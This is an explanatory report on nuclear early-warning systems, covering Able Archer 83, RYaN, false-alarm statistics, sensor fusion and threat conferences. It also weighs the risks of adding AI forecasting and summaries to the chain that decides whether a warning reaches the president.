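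### Able Archer, November 1983

In November 1983 the Soviet Union raised its alert in response to Able Archer 83, a NATO command exercise held from November 7 to 11 in which headquarters practiced releasing nuclear weapons. NATO ran the exercise every year, but the 1983 version introduced a scenario that moved forces step by step from normal readiness to general alert, and staff tested new release procedures. Unredacted's *Nate Jones, Able Archer 83*, a guide to a collection of documents on the episode, adds that a connected exercise had flown 19,000 US soldiers to Europe on 170 radio-silent flights. Some US aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads.

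The Soviet Union responded with steps that US intelligence had previously seen only in real crises. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them. Air forces stopped all flights except intelligence missions, probably to keep as many aircraft as possible ready for combat, and some units went on 30-minute readiness around the clock. Viktor Yesin, then an officer in the missile forces, later said that those forces also went on combat alert and that headquarters received updates on the exercise every six or eight hours. The alert had apparently ended by November 11.

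Nobody outside Russia knows exactly who ordered these measures or what Yuri Andropov, the gravely ill general secretary, knew. The National Security Archive (2018) notes that the public Politburo minutes do not mention the exercise and that Andropov was holding his important discussions at his hospital bedside. According to Yesin, Ogarkov was in the armed forces' protected command post at the height of the alert.

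The decision on the US side is clearer. According to Slate (2021), American officers who saw the Soviets take such steps would ordinarily respond with similar ones, if only to show they were watching. Leonard Perroots, who ran intelligence for US air forces in Europe, told his commander about the Soviet activity and advised against raising the real alert level. The National Security Archive's *Able Archer War Scare “Potentially Disastrous”* (2021) recounts that Perroots later asked what might have happened if the United States had begun "a precautionary generation of forces". The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board concluded that the officers in charge were right to do nothing, though they had acted "out of instinct, not informed guidance". Nobody had told them that Soviet leaders might genuinely fear an attack.

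How afraid the Soviets were is still in dispute. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* notes that the board had no original Soviet documents, and that the analysts who dismissed the scare in 1984 reportedly stand by their judgment. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* (2021) cites Reagan's national security adviser, who recalled that the president saw the most alarming reports as part of a wider Soviet "war-scare" campaign against US missile deployments. Soviet officers' accounts also differ. Yesin said they knew NATO was holding an exercise but could not completely rule out a strike. Andrian Danilevich, a senior strategist, recalled great tension but no sense in the General Staff of an immediate threat, and suspected the KGB of exaggerating military matters it did not understand.

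The Soviet alert is better documented than the fear behind it. This gap in the evidence matters less than it might seem to the danger at the time, because Perroots could see the aircraft but had to judge the motive, and pilots preparing to attack would have looked much the same as pilots afraid of being attacked.

### Russia's order of 2022, and since

On February 27, 2022, three days after Russia invaded Ukraine, President Putin personally ordered his defense minister and chief of the general staff, on television, to put the country's deterrent forces on a "special regime of combat duty". The phrase did not match any alert level known to outside analysts. The minister reported the next day that command posts for the missile forces, two fleets and long-range aviation had begun working with extra staff. US officials said they saw no significant movement of weapons. They left the US alert level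 unchanged and postponed a routine missile test. Putin's order seems to have added staff to the chain of command more than it moved weapons.

Some signals are hard to verify. In August 2025, after threatening remarks by the former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev, President Trump wrote that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to "the appropriate regions". He did not say whether they were nuclear-armed or only nuclear-powered. Because submarines patrol in secret, the public could not tell whether anything had changed.

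In October 2026, 17 countries took part in NATO's annual nuclear exercise, Steadfast Noon, which was training and not a change of alert. *NATO launches nuclear deterrence drill as tensions rise globally* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reported that NATO announced the exercise beforehand, said it involved no live weapons and denied any link to current events. *NATO presses ahead with nuclear exercise despite Russia's warning* (National Security News, 2026) noted that Russia had recently warned it could use nuclear weapons to defend its territory. Wang's *NATO nuclear exercise exacerbates regional tensions* (2026), published on the Chinese military's English-language site, interpreted the drill as a deliberate strengthening of NATO's nuclear posture after the last US-Russian treaty limiting strategic weapons expired. Advance notice probably makes an exercise less likely to be mistaken for preparation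 for an attack, but it has limits, because an adversary may suspect that the exercise is a cover. In 1983, KGB headquarters warned its officers to expect an attack disguised as maneuvers.

### Two alert systems driving each other

Paul Bracken, a political scientist at Yale, gave the classic account of the danger in *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* (1983). He argued that the US and Soviet warning and alert systems had become so closely linked that they behaved like a single system. One side takes a precaution, and the other side detects it and interprets it as preparation for war. The second side then takes its own precautions, which the first side detects. Every step can be defensive and reasonable while both countries move closer to war. Bracken compared this with the mobilizations of 1914.

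Whether alert levels keep rising depends on how strongly each side responds to the other. Suppose each side answers a step with one half as large. A single precaution then leads to steps of 1, ½, ¼ and so on, which shrink toward zero and add up to two steps in total. If each side matches the other's steps in full, alert levels rise until both sides reach their highest alert.

In practice, alerts have subsided without nuclear war, including repeated U.S. alerts over three decades. The Soviet Union barely responded in 1973, Perroots advised against responding in 1983, and the United States did not change its alert level in 2022. Leaders and officers can therefore stop the process Bracken described, often by declining to respond.

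These cases are weaker evidence that alert escalation will always stop. No crisis has had both superpowers at their highest alert levels at once, the situation that worried Bracken most. Restraint also depended partly on luck, including a peace congress in Moscow in 1973 and one officer's instinct in 1983. Slate's description of American practice suggests that the normal response would have been a matching increase in alert levels.

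### RYaN, an early attempt to automate strategic warning

In 1981 Andropov, then head of the KGB, told its officers that their main task was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike. The resulting program became known as RYaN, from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". It had two parts that are easy to confuse: a worldwide watch for signs of an attack and a computer model of the balance of power.

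KGB stations abroad kept the watch by looking for indicators on a list. A February 1983 cable gave them seven immediate and thirteen longer-term tasks, including observing missile depots, nuclear decision-makers and blood bank stocks. London officers were supposed to report changes in the price of donated blood, although, as the Nuclear Museum points out, nobody in Britain paid for blood. Stations had to report every two weeks even if they had found nothing. The list eventually grew to 292 indicators. In 1986, East German intelligence said it could cover 226 of them, to varying degrees.

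*Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, describes how officers had to report alarming information even when they did not believe it. The reports alarmed Moscow, which then asked for more. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was spying for Britain, called this a "vicious circle".

The computer model is known mainly from the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board. The KGB began using it in 1979, and about 200 employees fed it data. It combined 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly chosen from the economic, military and political factors that the Soviets thought had decided the Second World War. The model rated Soviet power as a percentage of US power. The program's experts considered 60% safe and 70% comfortable. By 1984 the figure had fallen to 45%. If it fell to 40%, the KGB and the military were to tell political leaders that they could not guarantee the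 country's security.

The model estimated relative strength, not the likelihood of an attack. Even if its estimates were accurate, any conclusion about an attack depended on the KGB analysts' assumption that a much stronger United States might strike first. The board suspected that Soviet leaders gave the figures particular weight because almost all of them had trained as engineers. But it found no evidence that the model was tied to any military plan, and it could not tell how much the model influenced the Politburo, which reportedly received results every month.

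Benjamin Fischer, a retired CIA officer who contributed to *Forecasting Nuclear War*, found no sign in the East German files that anyone had ranked or weighted the indicators, and noted repeated software problems. This may not contradict the board, since the weights were in the model and Fischer was describing the checklist. Colom Piella (2024), in *¿Un ataque con misiles nucleares?*, goes further and argues that RYaN probably did not have the central role in the November 1983 crisis that is commonly attributed to it. The East Germans did not begin systematic collection until 1985. RYaN is therefore better evidence of how automated warning can go wrong than of how close the program came to causing a war.

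### Forecasting attacks with AI

Companies now offer governments a far more capable version of the same service. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, a critical account, describes Rhombus Power, which holds a $200 million US Air Force contract for an AI platform for strategic decisions. Retired General Stanley McChrystal, who advises the company, says it predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine better than the US security establishment did. The company also says it helped calm a clash between India and Pakistan by showing that activity at Pakistani bases was not nuclear preparation, though it could have looked that way.

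An AI system that looked for innocent explanations would have an advantage over RYaN, which asked its officers for signs of an attack and gave them little reason to consider other causes. AI can also draw on satellite images and intercepted communications without relying on an officer who is afraid to send an empty report. It could still repeat RYaN's circular reasoning if analysts kept collecting data on whatever it had flagged and counted the extra material as confirmation.

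Rhombus reportedly made about 32,000 predictions in 2023 and got 25,000 of them (78%) right. Overall accuracy is a poor measure of a nuclear warning system, because a program that predicted "no nuclear attack" every day since 1945 would have been right every day but could never have warned of an attack. The false alarm rate matters more. If a system assesses one adversary every week for 20 years, it makes about 1,000 assessments. If the adversary prepares a real attack in one of those weeks, and the system catches it but wrongly flags 1% of the other weeks, it will raise about 11 alarms, 10 of them false. With a 22% error rate, there would be about 220 false alarms.

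Each false alarm could prompt a real alert that the other side would see, or an attack. US planners use the phrase "left of launch" for stopping an enemy's missiles before they leave the ground, by cyberattack, sabotage or bombing, which requires a forecast. RYaN had a similar purpose. It was meant to gain time for what the 1983 cable called retaliatory measures, which historians read as a preemptive strike. The New Republic also quotes Shanahan's warning that AI able to track other countries' nuclear forces continuously could make those countries doubt they could retaliate, and so tempt them to strike first. Such tracking would presumably also tempt them to disperse their forces earlier in a crisis, giving the forecasting system more activity to flag.

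In 1990, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board proposed that analysts handle such forecasts by setting out every major explanation of the evidence, with a probability for each and an estimate of the harm that would follow from wrongly rejecting it. Under this proposal, an analyst in 1984 might reasonably have thought that Soviet fear was mostly propaganda, but would still have had to tell the president that treating real fear as propaganda was the more dangerous mistake. An AI system could produce such an assessment, but a single figure for the chance of attack would leave out the possibility that mattered most in 1983, that the other side was preparing because it was afraid.

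## Detecting a launch and judging whether it is an attack

Tactical warning usually starts with an infrared satellite. The United States launched its first Defense Support Program satellite in 1970. The program's sensors also detected forest fires, volcanic eruptions and, in 1991, Iraqi missiles. Albon (2026), in *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*, reported that the Space Force retired the last two satellites in September 2026 as it prepared to field a new generation.

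A 2011 Strategic Command instruction, which the research group Nautilus Institute has analyzed, calls for warning that is timely, accurate, continuous and unambiguous. The earliest warning is the least accurate because it is based on a few seconds of data from one kind of sensor. Turning a heat reading into a statement that the country is under attack takes several more steps, and people decide at only some of them.

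### From a plume to a statement of confidence

If a missile takes off from a silo field in Russia, an infrared satellite detects the plume and sends the data to the ground, where software processes it for the 11th Space Warning Squadron in Colorado. The squadron formally accepted new processing software in September 2025, according to Space Operations Command, its parent organization in the Space Force. Space Systems Command, which bought the software, says it allows faster detection and longer tracking.

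The system then compares the infrared signature, the pattern of heat from the burning motor, with those of missiles that satellites have detected before. Hart and Goldwater (1980) described this step in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, after investigating the system for the Senate. If the reading passes a preset threshold, the system raises an alert automatically, as Saltini and colleagues explain. Until then, people have influenced the outcome only by choosing that threshold.

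The crew on duty makes the first decision, which is whether the heat came from a missile and whether the satellite is working properly, since moving or reconfiguring a sensor can produce unusual readings. Meanwhile, software calculates the missile's path, where it will land and how long it will take. Early in the flight, the predicted landing area is wide and is called a threat fan. In March 1980, the threat fan for one missile in a Soviet training launch included parts of North America, although the missile came down in Kamchatka, in the Soviet Far East.

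The number of missiles and their direction help distinguish a test from an attack, and the National Security Archive notes that early satellites served this purpose by detecting both. One missile flying toward a known test range is probably a test, and two hundred flying over the Arctic are not. A few missiles on an unfamiliar path are harder to judge. Software can supply the count and the path, but a person has to decide whether they indicate an attack.

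Radar picks up the missile some minutes later. In the 1980 system, radars on the US coasts would detect submarine missiles within minutes of launch, and the far northern radars would detect missiles from Soviet territory several minutes after that. Another radar would track those missiles near the end of their flight. Radar detects echoes from solid objects, which provides the second kind of evidence that dual phenomenology requires.

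Saltini and colleagues describe a US rule that at least two independent sensor systems must detect a threat before the system issues an alert. In Hart and Goldwater's account, however, crews start evaluating on satellite data alone, and radar data then help to resolve the evaluation. Radar data might also be lost, because submarine-launched missiles could destroy many of the ground radars and command posts early in an attack. Officers would then have to judge the rest of the attack with whatever survived.

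The commander of NORAD then judges whether all the available data indicate a threat to North America, and tells the officers on the threat conference how confident he or she is in that judgment, in words such as medium or high confidence.

Hart and Goldwater recommended keeping the officers who judge whether an attack is real separate from those responsible for responding. Nobody they interviewed disagreed with the recommendation, though they admitted that hardly anyone had studied the question formally. One reason for it is that a commander whose bombers would be destroyed if they stayed on the runway during an attack has a strong motive to believe a warning early. The separation is incomplete today because Strategic Command takes part in both jobs.

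### Why a detector that misses nothing raises false alarms

Many heat sources look like missiles to a satellite. US command posts held 78 conferences in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980 to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America. None of the detections turned out to be an attack. Hart and Goldwater described the balance between detecting every launch and not swamping the system with irrelevant readings as "a continuing problem".

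An invented example shows why no threshold can solve the problem. Suppose software scores every heat source by how much it resembles a missile. Innocent sources average 0 and missiles average 4, and the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The satellites detect 10,000 innocent sources a month, and the system raises an alert whenever a score passes the threshold. The second column of the table shows the false alarms at each threshold.

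| Missiles missed | False alarms a month, averages 4 apart | False alarms a month, averages 6 apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 44 | 230 | Fewer than 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,800 | 18 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 7,700 | 1,100 |

Lowering the alert threshold catches more of the faint missiles but also flags more of the brightest fires. To miss no missiles, the system would have to raise an alert for everything. Designers accept a low threshold because crews can dismiss a false alarm, but nobody can make up for a missed attack.

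The last column shows a better option, which is for the software to measure something that pushes the two groups further apart. False alarms then fall steeply without any more missed missiles. A second kind of sensor provides such a measurement, and machine learning that considers more features of each track might too. Making the satellites more sensitive can have the opposite effect, because they also pick up more faint innocent sources. John Stengel, an executive at the defense company Northrop Grumman, told the defense technology outlet C4ISRNET that more sensitive sensors produce more false tracks.

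Sodders (2023) reported in *Inaugural “Fight Tonight” Winning Innovation Project Currently in Software Development* that Space Force personnel were tracking more than 6,500 potential missile events a month, with about 1,200 false alarms for every real event. These figures imply only five or six real events a month. That looks low for a period when Russia was firing missiles at Ukraine, so the two figures may not cover exactly the same events.

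### What a second kind of sensor adds

The probability of an attack after an alert depends on both the alert and how likely an attack was beforehand. By Bayes' rule, the odds of an attack after the alert equal the odds before it multiplied by how many times more likely the alert is during an attack than without one. The numbers that follow are invented to illustrate the rule.

On a quiet day, the odds of an attack might be 1 to 1,000,000. If a satellite then detects an apparent launch, and such a signal is 1,000 times more likely during an attack than otherwise, the odds rise to 1 to 1,000, so the alert is still almost certainly false. If radar independently gives an equally strong signal, the odds rise by another factor of 1,000 and become even. In a crisis, the odds might start at 1 to 1,000, and the same two signals would raise them to 1,000 to 1.

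| Evidence | Odds of attack on a quiet day | Odds of attack in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 to 1,000,000 | 1 to 1,000 |
| One type of sensor | 1 to 1,000 | Even |
| Two independent types | Even | 1,000 to 1 |
| Two types that share a software fault | About 1 to 1,000 | About even |

Dual phenomenology makes a 1,000-fold difference in this example only because the two sensors make mistakes for different reasons. A forest fire gives off heat but puts no object in space for a radar to detect. A spent rocket body falling out of orbit can fool a radar, as one did in October 1979, but it has no burning motor for a satellite to detect. For both sensors to give a false alarm, they would have to make unrelated mistakes at the same time.

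In the last row, the false alarms come from a fault in software that handles both sets of data. Whenever the fault puts a false missile on the satellite display, it puts one on the radar display too, so the second display adds no information. This could be disastrous in a crisis, because a commander who assumed that the sensors were independent would believe the odds were 1,000 to 1 when they were even.

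Even a rare fault in the shared software can greatly weaken the evidence from two sensors that agree. Suppose each sensor gives a false signal once in 1,000 occasions, and only one in 100 of those false signals comes from the shared software. Both sensors will then give a false signal together about 11 times in a million, instead of once in a million. On a quiet day, that cuts the odds that two signals are real from even to about 1 to 11.

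AI that combines data from all the sensors could create a fault that affects both satellite and radar warnings. The satellites and radars would still rely on different physics, but their data would pass through one model before anyone saw a result. If the model had learned something false or received a bad update, it could misread both sources in the same way.

The 1980 system had a partial safeguard against false warnings. Data from the satellites and from the radars watching for submarine missiles went straight to all four main command posts, which also received NORAD's processed version. Data from the other radars reached the posts only through NORAD. In June 1980, duty officers saw missiles on the NORAD display and none on the direct one, which helped them recognize that the warning was false. Designers of an AI system could keep a similar safeguard by using separate programs for satellites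 and radars, training them on different data, and showing both results to a person who compares them.

### Software to reject false tracks

The best-documented AI project in US missile warning aims to reduce the 1,200 false alarms that crews see for each real event. A Space Force team proposed it in 2022 for an internal competition and won $3 million toward its $5.4 million budget. The software sorts real events from false ones as they come in, using dozens of features of each track, including its motion, speed and altitude. Sodders reported that in a test on more than 100,000 tracks, it removed 80% of the false ones without discarding a real one. At that rate, crews would see about 240 false alarms for each real event.

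The claim that the filter discarded no real tracks is harder to evaluate, because Sodders did not say how many of the tracks were real. If the mix matched everyday operations, about 83 were. Zero misses among 83 tracks is consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 3.6%, at 95% confidence. That rate would hardly matter in an attack by hundreds of missiles, but it could matter for a single missile from a submarine. The filter also works before the crew sees the track, so the crew might never get to judge a missile that it wrongly rejected.

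Northrop Grumman has been developing the software, and the Space Force planned to accept it for operations by early 2025. In November 2026, *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) still described the software's benefits as conditional on its success.

### One picture of every threat

The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, has a much more ambitious plan called the *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*. It asked companies to submit proposals by September 24, 2026, for AI that combines live video, satellite imagery, radar and other sensor data, and classified intelligence reports into a continuously updated picture of space and missile threats. Results must appear within five seconds of the data arriving, and preferably within two.

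The software would detect and classify events, attribute them to particular actors and predict how threats will behave. Each alert would carry a confidence score, and the outputs would include the reasoning and data sources behind them. These requirements would help a crew check the result, but the five seconds of processing do not indicate how long the check should take.

The plan leaves open how much a person would have to do. The alerts are meant to support an "analyst-in-the-loop", a "human-on-the-loop" (someone who supervises and can step in) or fully automated workflows. On the ten-level scale of automation, these range from about level 5, where the software acts only with a person's approval, to level 7 or above. The software would also send its results directly to other machines.

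The Defense Innovation Unit's description of the project does not mention nuclear weapons. Peck (2026), in *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*, places the project in missile defense, where operators must quickly decide which incoming missiles to target with scarce, expensive interceptors. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that nuclear uses of AI at the Pentagon are "clearly taking a back seat" for now to planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

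Conventional and nuclear systems overlap, however. The Space Force unit that runs the warning satellites and radars also cues missile defenses and warns of both long-range and regional missile attacks. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop worried that AI could spread from conventional systems into nuclear ones because the two share so much equipment. But mistakes have different consequences in each. A missile defense crew that acts on a false track wastes an interceptor, so an alert threshold that suits the crew may be far too low for an officer deciding whether to wake the president.

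### Would AI make warnings more reliable?

One argument for AI is that crews who dismiss more than a thousand false alarms for each real event may dismiss the real one as well, or take too long to notice it. Agahi adds that AI could detect sensor malfunctions by spotting unusual patterns in the readings. Technical failures have caused several past false alarms. Saltini and colleagues expect AI fusion to speed up confirmation and help tell warheads from decoys. Faster assessment could leave more time for the people deciding what to do.

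In the odds example, if AI removed 80% of the false signals from each sensor and missed no real ones, each signal would be five times stronger as evidence. Two independent signals on a quiet day would then give odds of 25 to 1 instead of even odds. But if the same software also caused both sensors to give a false signal together once in 100,000 occasions, the odds would be only about 1 to 10. Improving each sensor separately would barely raise those odds while the shared fault remained.

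A lack of real data makes such faults hard to find. The workshop participants concluded that AI is most useful where there are clear measures of success, plenty of real data and people able to check the output, and riskiest where these are missing. Launch detection largely meets these conditions, because missile tests, space launches and recent wars have supplied data on many real plumes, and false alarms occur every day. Judging whether launches amount to a nuclear attack does not meet them, because there is no recorded data from such an attack.

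Developers can simulate attacks, and the Defense Innovation Unit will favor companies that can use synthetic data to evaluate threat scenarios. Simulations help, but they contain only the kinds of attack that someone thought of. They can also distort confidence scores. Suppose developers train a model on equal numbers of simulated attacks and false alarms, so that its scores are based on the two being equally likely beforehand. A score of 99.9% would then mean that the evidence multiplies the odds of an attack by about 1,000. On the quiet day in the example, the real chance of an attack would be about 0.1%.

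Developers can correct the score only by estimating how likely an attack was to begin with. That estimate depends on politics, such as whether the two countries are in a crisis and what the adversary could hope to gain. Agahi's main objection is that AI may be good at detecting launches but lack the political and military context needed to tell whether a launch is a real threat. In the odds table, that context is the difference between the two columns, and it matters as much as an entire type of sensor.

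The objection that machines cannot judge context is weaker than it used to be. Current AI models can read intelligence reports and follow a diplomatic crisis, and the Defense Innovation Unit wants to give its system classified intelligence. People also misjudge context, as the Soviet Union may have done during Able Archer. But if a system mixes intelligence with sensor data, a commander could count the same crisis twice, once in the system's assessment and again in their own.

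Suppose intelligence about a crisis raises the odds of an attack from 1:1,000,000 to 1:1,000, and a satellite signal then makes them even. If the software has already factored the crisis into its assessment of the signal and the commander factors it in again, the odds will seem to be 1,000:1 in favor of an attack. No one in the room would be able to see the mistake. A display that showed the sensor evidence separately from the intelligence would let the commander count each once.

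## Threat conferences: how a warning reaches a leader

Officers use threat conferences to decide whether someone more senior needs to hear about a warning. Hart and Goldwater described three kinds in use in 1980.

| Conference | Who joined | What they had to settle | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile Display | Duty officers at NORAD, Strategic Air Command, the Pentagon command center and its backup in Maryland | Whether the signal could threaten North America | NORAD's commander judged that there was a threat or that there was none |
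| Threat Assessment | More senior officers, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs | What kind of threat it was, and how to help the forces survive it | In June 1980, NORAD's commander confirmed that there was no threat and the Pentagon duty officer closed the call |
| Missile Attack | All senior officials, including the president | How to respond | Nobody had ever held one |

In a typical case, the Pentagon center opened a Missile Display Conference while NORAD's command director contacted the sensor sites. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*, the director then quickly told everyone on the line whether the missile threatened North America.

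According to a table in the National Security Archive (1977), the only White House participant in a Threat Assessment Conference was a duty officer from the White House Communications Agency. If NORAD's assessment was medium or high, the call immediately became a Missile Attack Conference, and the national security adviser joined. The most senior person on the line could then ask for the president without clearance. In a call about hostile aircraft, by contrast, the national security adviser or a deputy had to clear such requests from anyone below the top few officials. In a missile warning, NORAD's assessment therefore determined whether the president could be brought in at once.

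### 3,850 calls and no Missile Attack Conference

In 1979 the command posts held 1,544 routine Missile Display Conferences, for events such as a change in a sensor's position, and 78 more to evaluate possible threats to North America. In the first half of 1980 they held 2,159 routine conferences and 69 to evaluate possible threats. The overall rate rose from about four a day in 1979 to about twelve a day in the first half of 1980. The senators did not explain the increase.

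Only 147 of the calls, or about one in 26, concerned a possible threat. Four Threat Assessment Conferences took place in the same period, triggered by a falling rocket body, simulated data in NORAD's computer, a Soviet training launch and a faulty chip.

Routine calls more than doubled from their late-1970s level and threat evaluations rose fourfold, according to a 1985 Naval Postgraduate School study cited in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16* (Hayes, 2026). Only six of the events led to Threat Assessment Conferences.

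These figures show that officers were good at discarding false warnings, but not how they would have handled a real one. They also understate how close a false warning came to the president. In November 1979, someone woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to report a Soviet missile attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* reports that Brzezinski was about to telephone Carter when the warning turned out to be false. If he had called, Carter would have heard of an attack even though no one had opened a Missile Attack Conference.

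Discarding a warning also takes time. Brzezinski's military assistant, Colonel William Odom, recorded how long two Threat Assessment Conferences lasted. *Daily Report Item* (Odom, 1978) describes one that lasted seven minutes, until NORAD found a computer mistake at a radar site. An attack had seemed very unlikely from the start, because that radar was one of the last in the warning sequence and earlier sensors should have detected missiles first. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reports that officers dismissed the Soviet training launch in five minutes, a third of the flight time of a missile from a nearby submarine.

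### Starting the engines before the conference

Bombers on a runway may not be able to wait five minutes. When the faulty chip put false missiles on Strategic Air Command's display in June 1980, officers took less than two minutes to order bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. According to a chronology in the National Security Archive, false missiles appeared on the Pentagon's display twelve minutes after they first appeared at Strategic Air Command, and the Pentagon duty officer then opened a Missile Display Conference. During the Soviet training launch in March 1980, Strategic Air Command changed its readiness two minutes before the Threat Assessment Conference began.

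Hart and Goldwater thought that the head of Strategic Air Command had to have this authority. The case for it depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that losing the bombers on the ground would be 10,000 times as bad as starting their engines for nothing. Starting the engines is then worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack is above 1 in 10,000. Launching missiles at another country by mistake would be far worse than starting engines for nothing, so the chance of an attack would have to be far higher to justify a launch.

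Officers could therefore protect the bombers even when they knew the data were ambiguous. In a 1980 memo reported by TIME, Defense Secretary Harold Brown relied on the same distinction when he assured President Carter that nobody would take "irretrievable actions" on ambiguous computer information.

Protective steps can continue after a warning has been judged false. In the June 1980 incident, the Pentagon duty officer opened a Threat Assessment Conference after all the command posts had concluded that the data were false, to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference also started preparations to protect the command posts, and Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no attack. According to a memo in the National Security Archive, the national airborne command post, near Washington, had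 taxied into position for takeoff before a Pentagon officer told its crew to hold.

Strategic Air Command then changed its duty officer's instructions. The officer had been ordered to alert the bomber and tanker crews on any indication of attack. Under most conditions, the officer now had to first compare NORAD's data with the data coming directly from the sensors. This check makes a mistaken alert less likely, but it causes a short delay in a real attack. The check matters more in a crisis, when a mistaken alert could lead the other side to alert its own forces.

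Officials who can act without the president to protect the country may also be authorized to fire weapons. In 2017, President Trump gave Defense Secretary Jim Mattis the authority to shoot down any missile that threatened the United States, but kept the decision on nuclear retaliation for himself. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump's year of living dangerously*, which drew on a book by the journalist Bob Woodward, Mattis slept in gym clothes to save time if a North Korean launch woke him.

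### Separating the judgment from the response

Hart and Goldwater's recommendation to separate attack assessment from response came out of a dispute over who should run the warning system. The Air Force had recently moved the warning sensors to Strategic Air Command and the communications to another command. NORAD kept little more than its command post and the job of interpreting the data. Officials throughout the Pentagon wanted one commander to manage the whole system, and Strategic Air Command was an obvious candidate.

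The senators agreed that one commander should manage the equipment, but wanted to keep the two judgments separate because both would be made under extreme tension and involve different considerations. In June 1980, Strategic Air Command could start its bombers' engines on its own, but its officers had to telephone NORAD, which had no bombers at risk, to find out whether the attack was real. NORAD's staff replied that they had no sign of missiles.

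The separation between assessing an attack and briefing the president on how to respond could be lost when it might matter most. According to Hayes, the 2011 Strategic Command instruction on missile warning makes that command's head responsible for assessing a missile attack if the usual command cannot. A backup is necessary because an attack could destroy NORAD's command post, but the same person would then do both jobs.

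### Skipping levels

The current process still works from the bottom up. According to Knight-Boyle, the defense secretary or the chairman of the Joint Chiefs would usually join the conference before the president and could then ask for the president to be brought in. The Pentagon center then contacts the White House Military Office, which connects the president to the secure line. If the president wants to discuss nuclear options, the Pentagon center opens a separate nuclear decision conference.

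The president would probably hear of a warning sooner if the country were already in a crisis. In a massive surprise attack, officers would probably skip the intermediate calls. That would save minutes, but the president would join the conference before anyone had time to sort out the evidence. After a false warning of a submarine missile off Oregon, Odom (1979) wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that the White House switchboard could have connected Brzezinski and Carter instantly, but they would have had "only the uncertain data".

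Even the type of missile may be unclear at that stage. Defense One's *'Is There Something Going On?'* (2017) reported from Strategic Command during a North Korean launch that identifying the missile usually took time because North Korea was experimenting with different missiles and configurations.

A president who joins suddenly may also not know who is speaking. In October 1977, Carter took part in a simulated Missile Attack Conference with more than 20 people on the line. David Aaron, Brzezinski's deputy, later told the National Security Archive (2024) that Carter had never met most of them and asked how he could take advice from people he did not know. Brzezinski soon asked the defense secretary to keep the number of participants to a minimum. The test was relatively easy because the planners had simulated an attack by land-based missiles to allow time for discussion.

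### What happens to doubt on the way up

Each call adds people who know less about the original signal. A radar crew knows how long a track lasted and whether the equipment has been unreliable lately. By the time the chairman of the Joint Chiefs joins, earlier participants may have condensed much of that detail into a phrase.

During the false warning off Oregon, one of three West Coast radars reported a missile with high confidence. Odom, woken at four in the morning, heard NORAD repeating "we have high confidence in the system". The phrase literally means the equipment was working, but a listener could easily take it to mean an attack was likely. A few weeks earlier, another radar had also reported a track with high confidence. The track was accurate, but the object was a piece of space debris falling out of orbit.

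The Pentagon duty officer still had doubts because the officer knew more than the phrase conveyed. According to Odom, the rules called for a "NUCFLASH" conference, a separate type of call for accidental or unexplained launches, which would have brought in Brzezinski, the defense secretary and the chairman. The officer considered calling one but didn't, because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. That judgment was right, but if the missile had been real, the country's leaders would have lost several minutes.

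Fixed categories are quick to say and hard to mishear, but they discard information. *What is NORAD's Role in Military Cyber Attack Warning?* (DeGering, 2016) describes the Pentagon's National Event Conference, on which the head of US Cyber Command must assess a possible cyberattack as "yes", "concern", "no" or "pending". "Concern" can mean that an attack may be in progress, which could cover a 5% suspicion or a 60% one. Canadian officers at NORAD also miss part of the discussion, because they have to leave the call when it turns to cyber information that only Americans may hear.

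Calls about regional missile attacks can also make a warning sound more certain than it is. Hayes reports that the 2011 instruction directs the Missile Warning Center to give regional commands a "worst case" and to identify any information it knows to be false. A worst case is useful to troops who need to take cover, but a national leader who hears it without that label may take it as a forecast.

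### Adding an AI summary

An AI-written summary could prevent some of these losses. It could keep "one radar out of three" next to "high confidence", list the sensors that should have detected a missile but did not, and bring a newcomer up to date without interrupting the discussion. In Carter's exercise, it could also have identified the speakers.

If everyone relied on the same summary, they would also share any mistakes in it. In June 1980, officers recognized the false attack partly because the command posts' displays showed different numbers, and partly because the numbers did not change as they would in a real attack. A single display for everyone would have removed the disagreement between command posts, and a fluent summary might have hidden the strange pattern.

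The incident also supports sharing displays between command posts. NORAD's staff could not see the false missiles because they had no way to see what their equipment was sending to the other posts. Engineers later gave them a display of the outgoing messages. The safest arrangement would probably let every post see the others' displays while still receiving its own data from the sensors, with any AI summary shown alongside.

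AI could have more influence where the rules make an assessment trigger a step automatically. Under the 1977 White House rules, a medium assessment from NORAD opened a Missile Attack Conference at once. If software drafted that assessment and NORAD's commander had a minute to approve it, a human would still be in the loop, but the software would in effect be proposing whether to involve the president. Software that strictly followed the NUCFLASH rule in 1979 would have opened the call that the duty officer decided against. Designers could let an AI system consider the silent second radar and recommend waiting, but that would give it the discretion the officer used.

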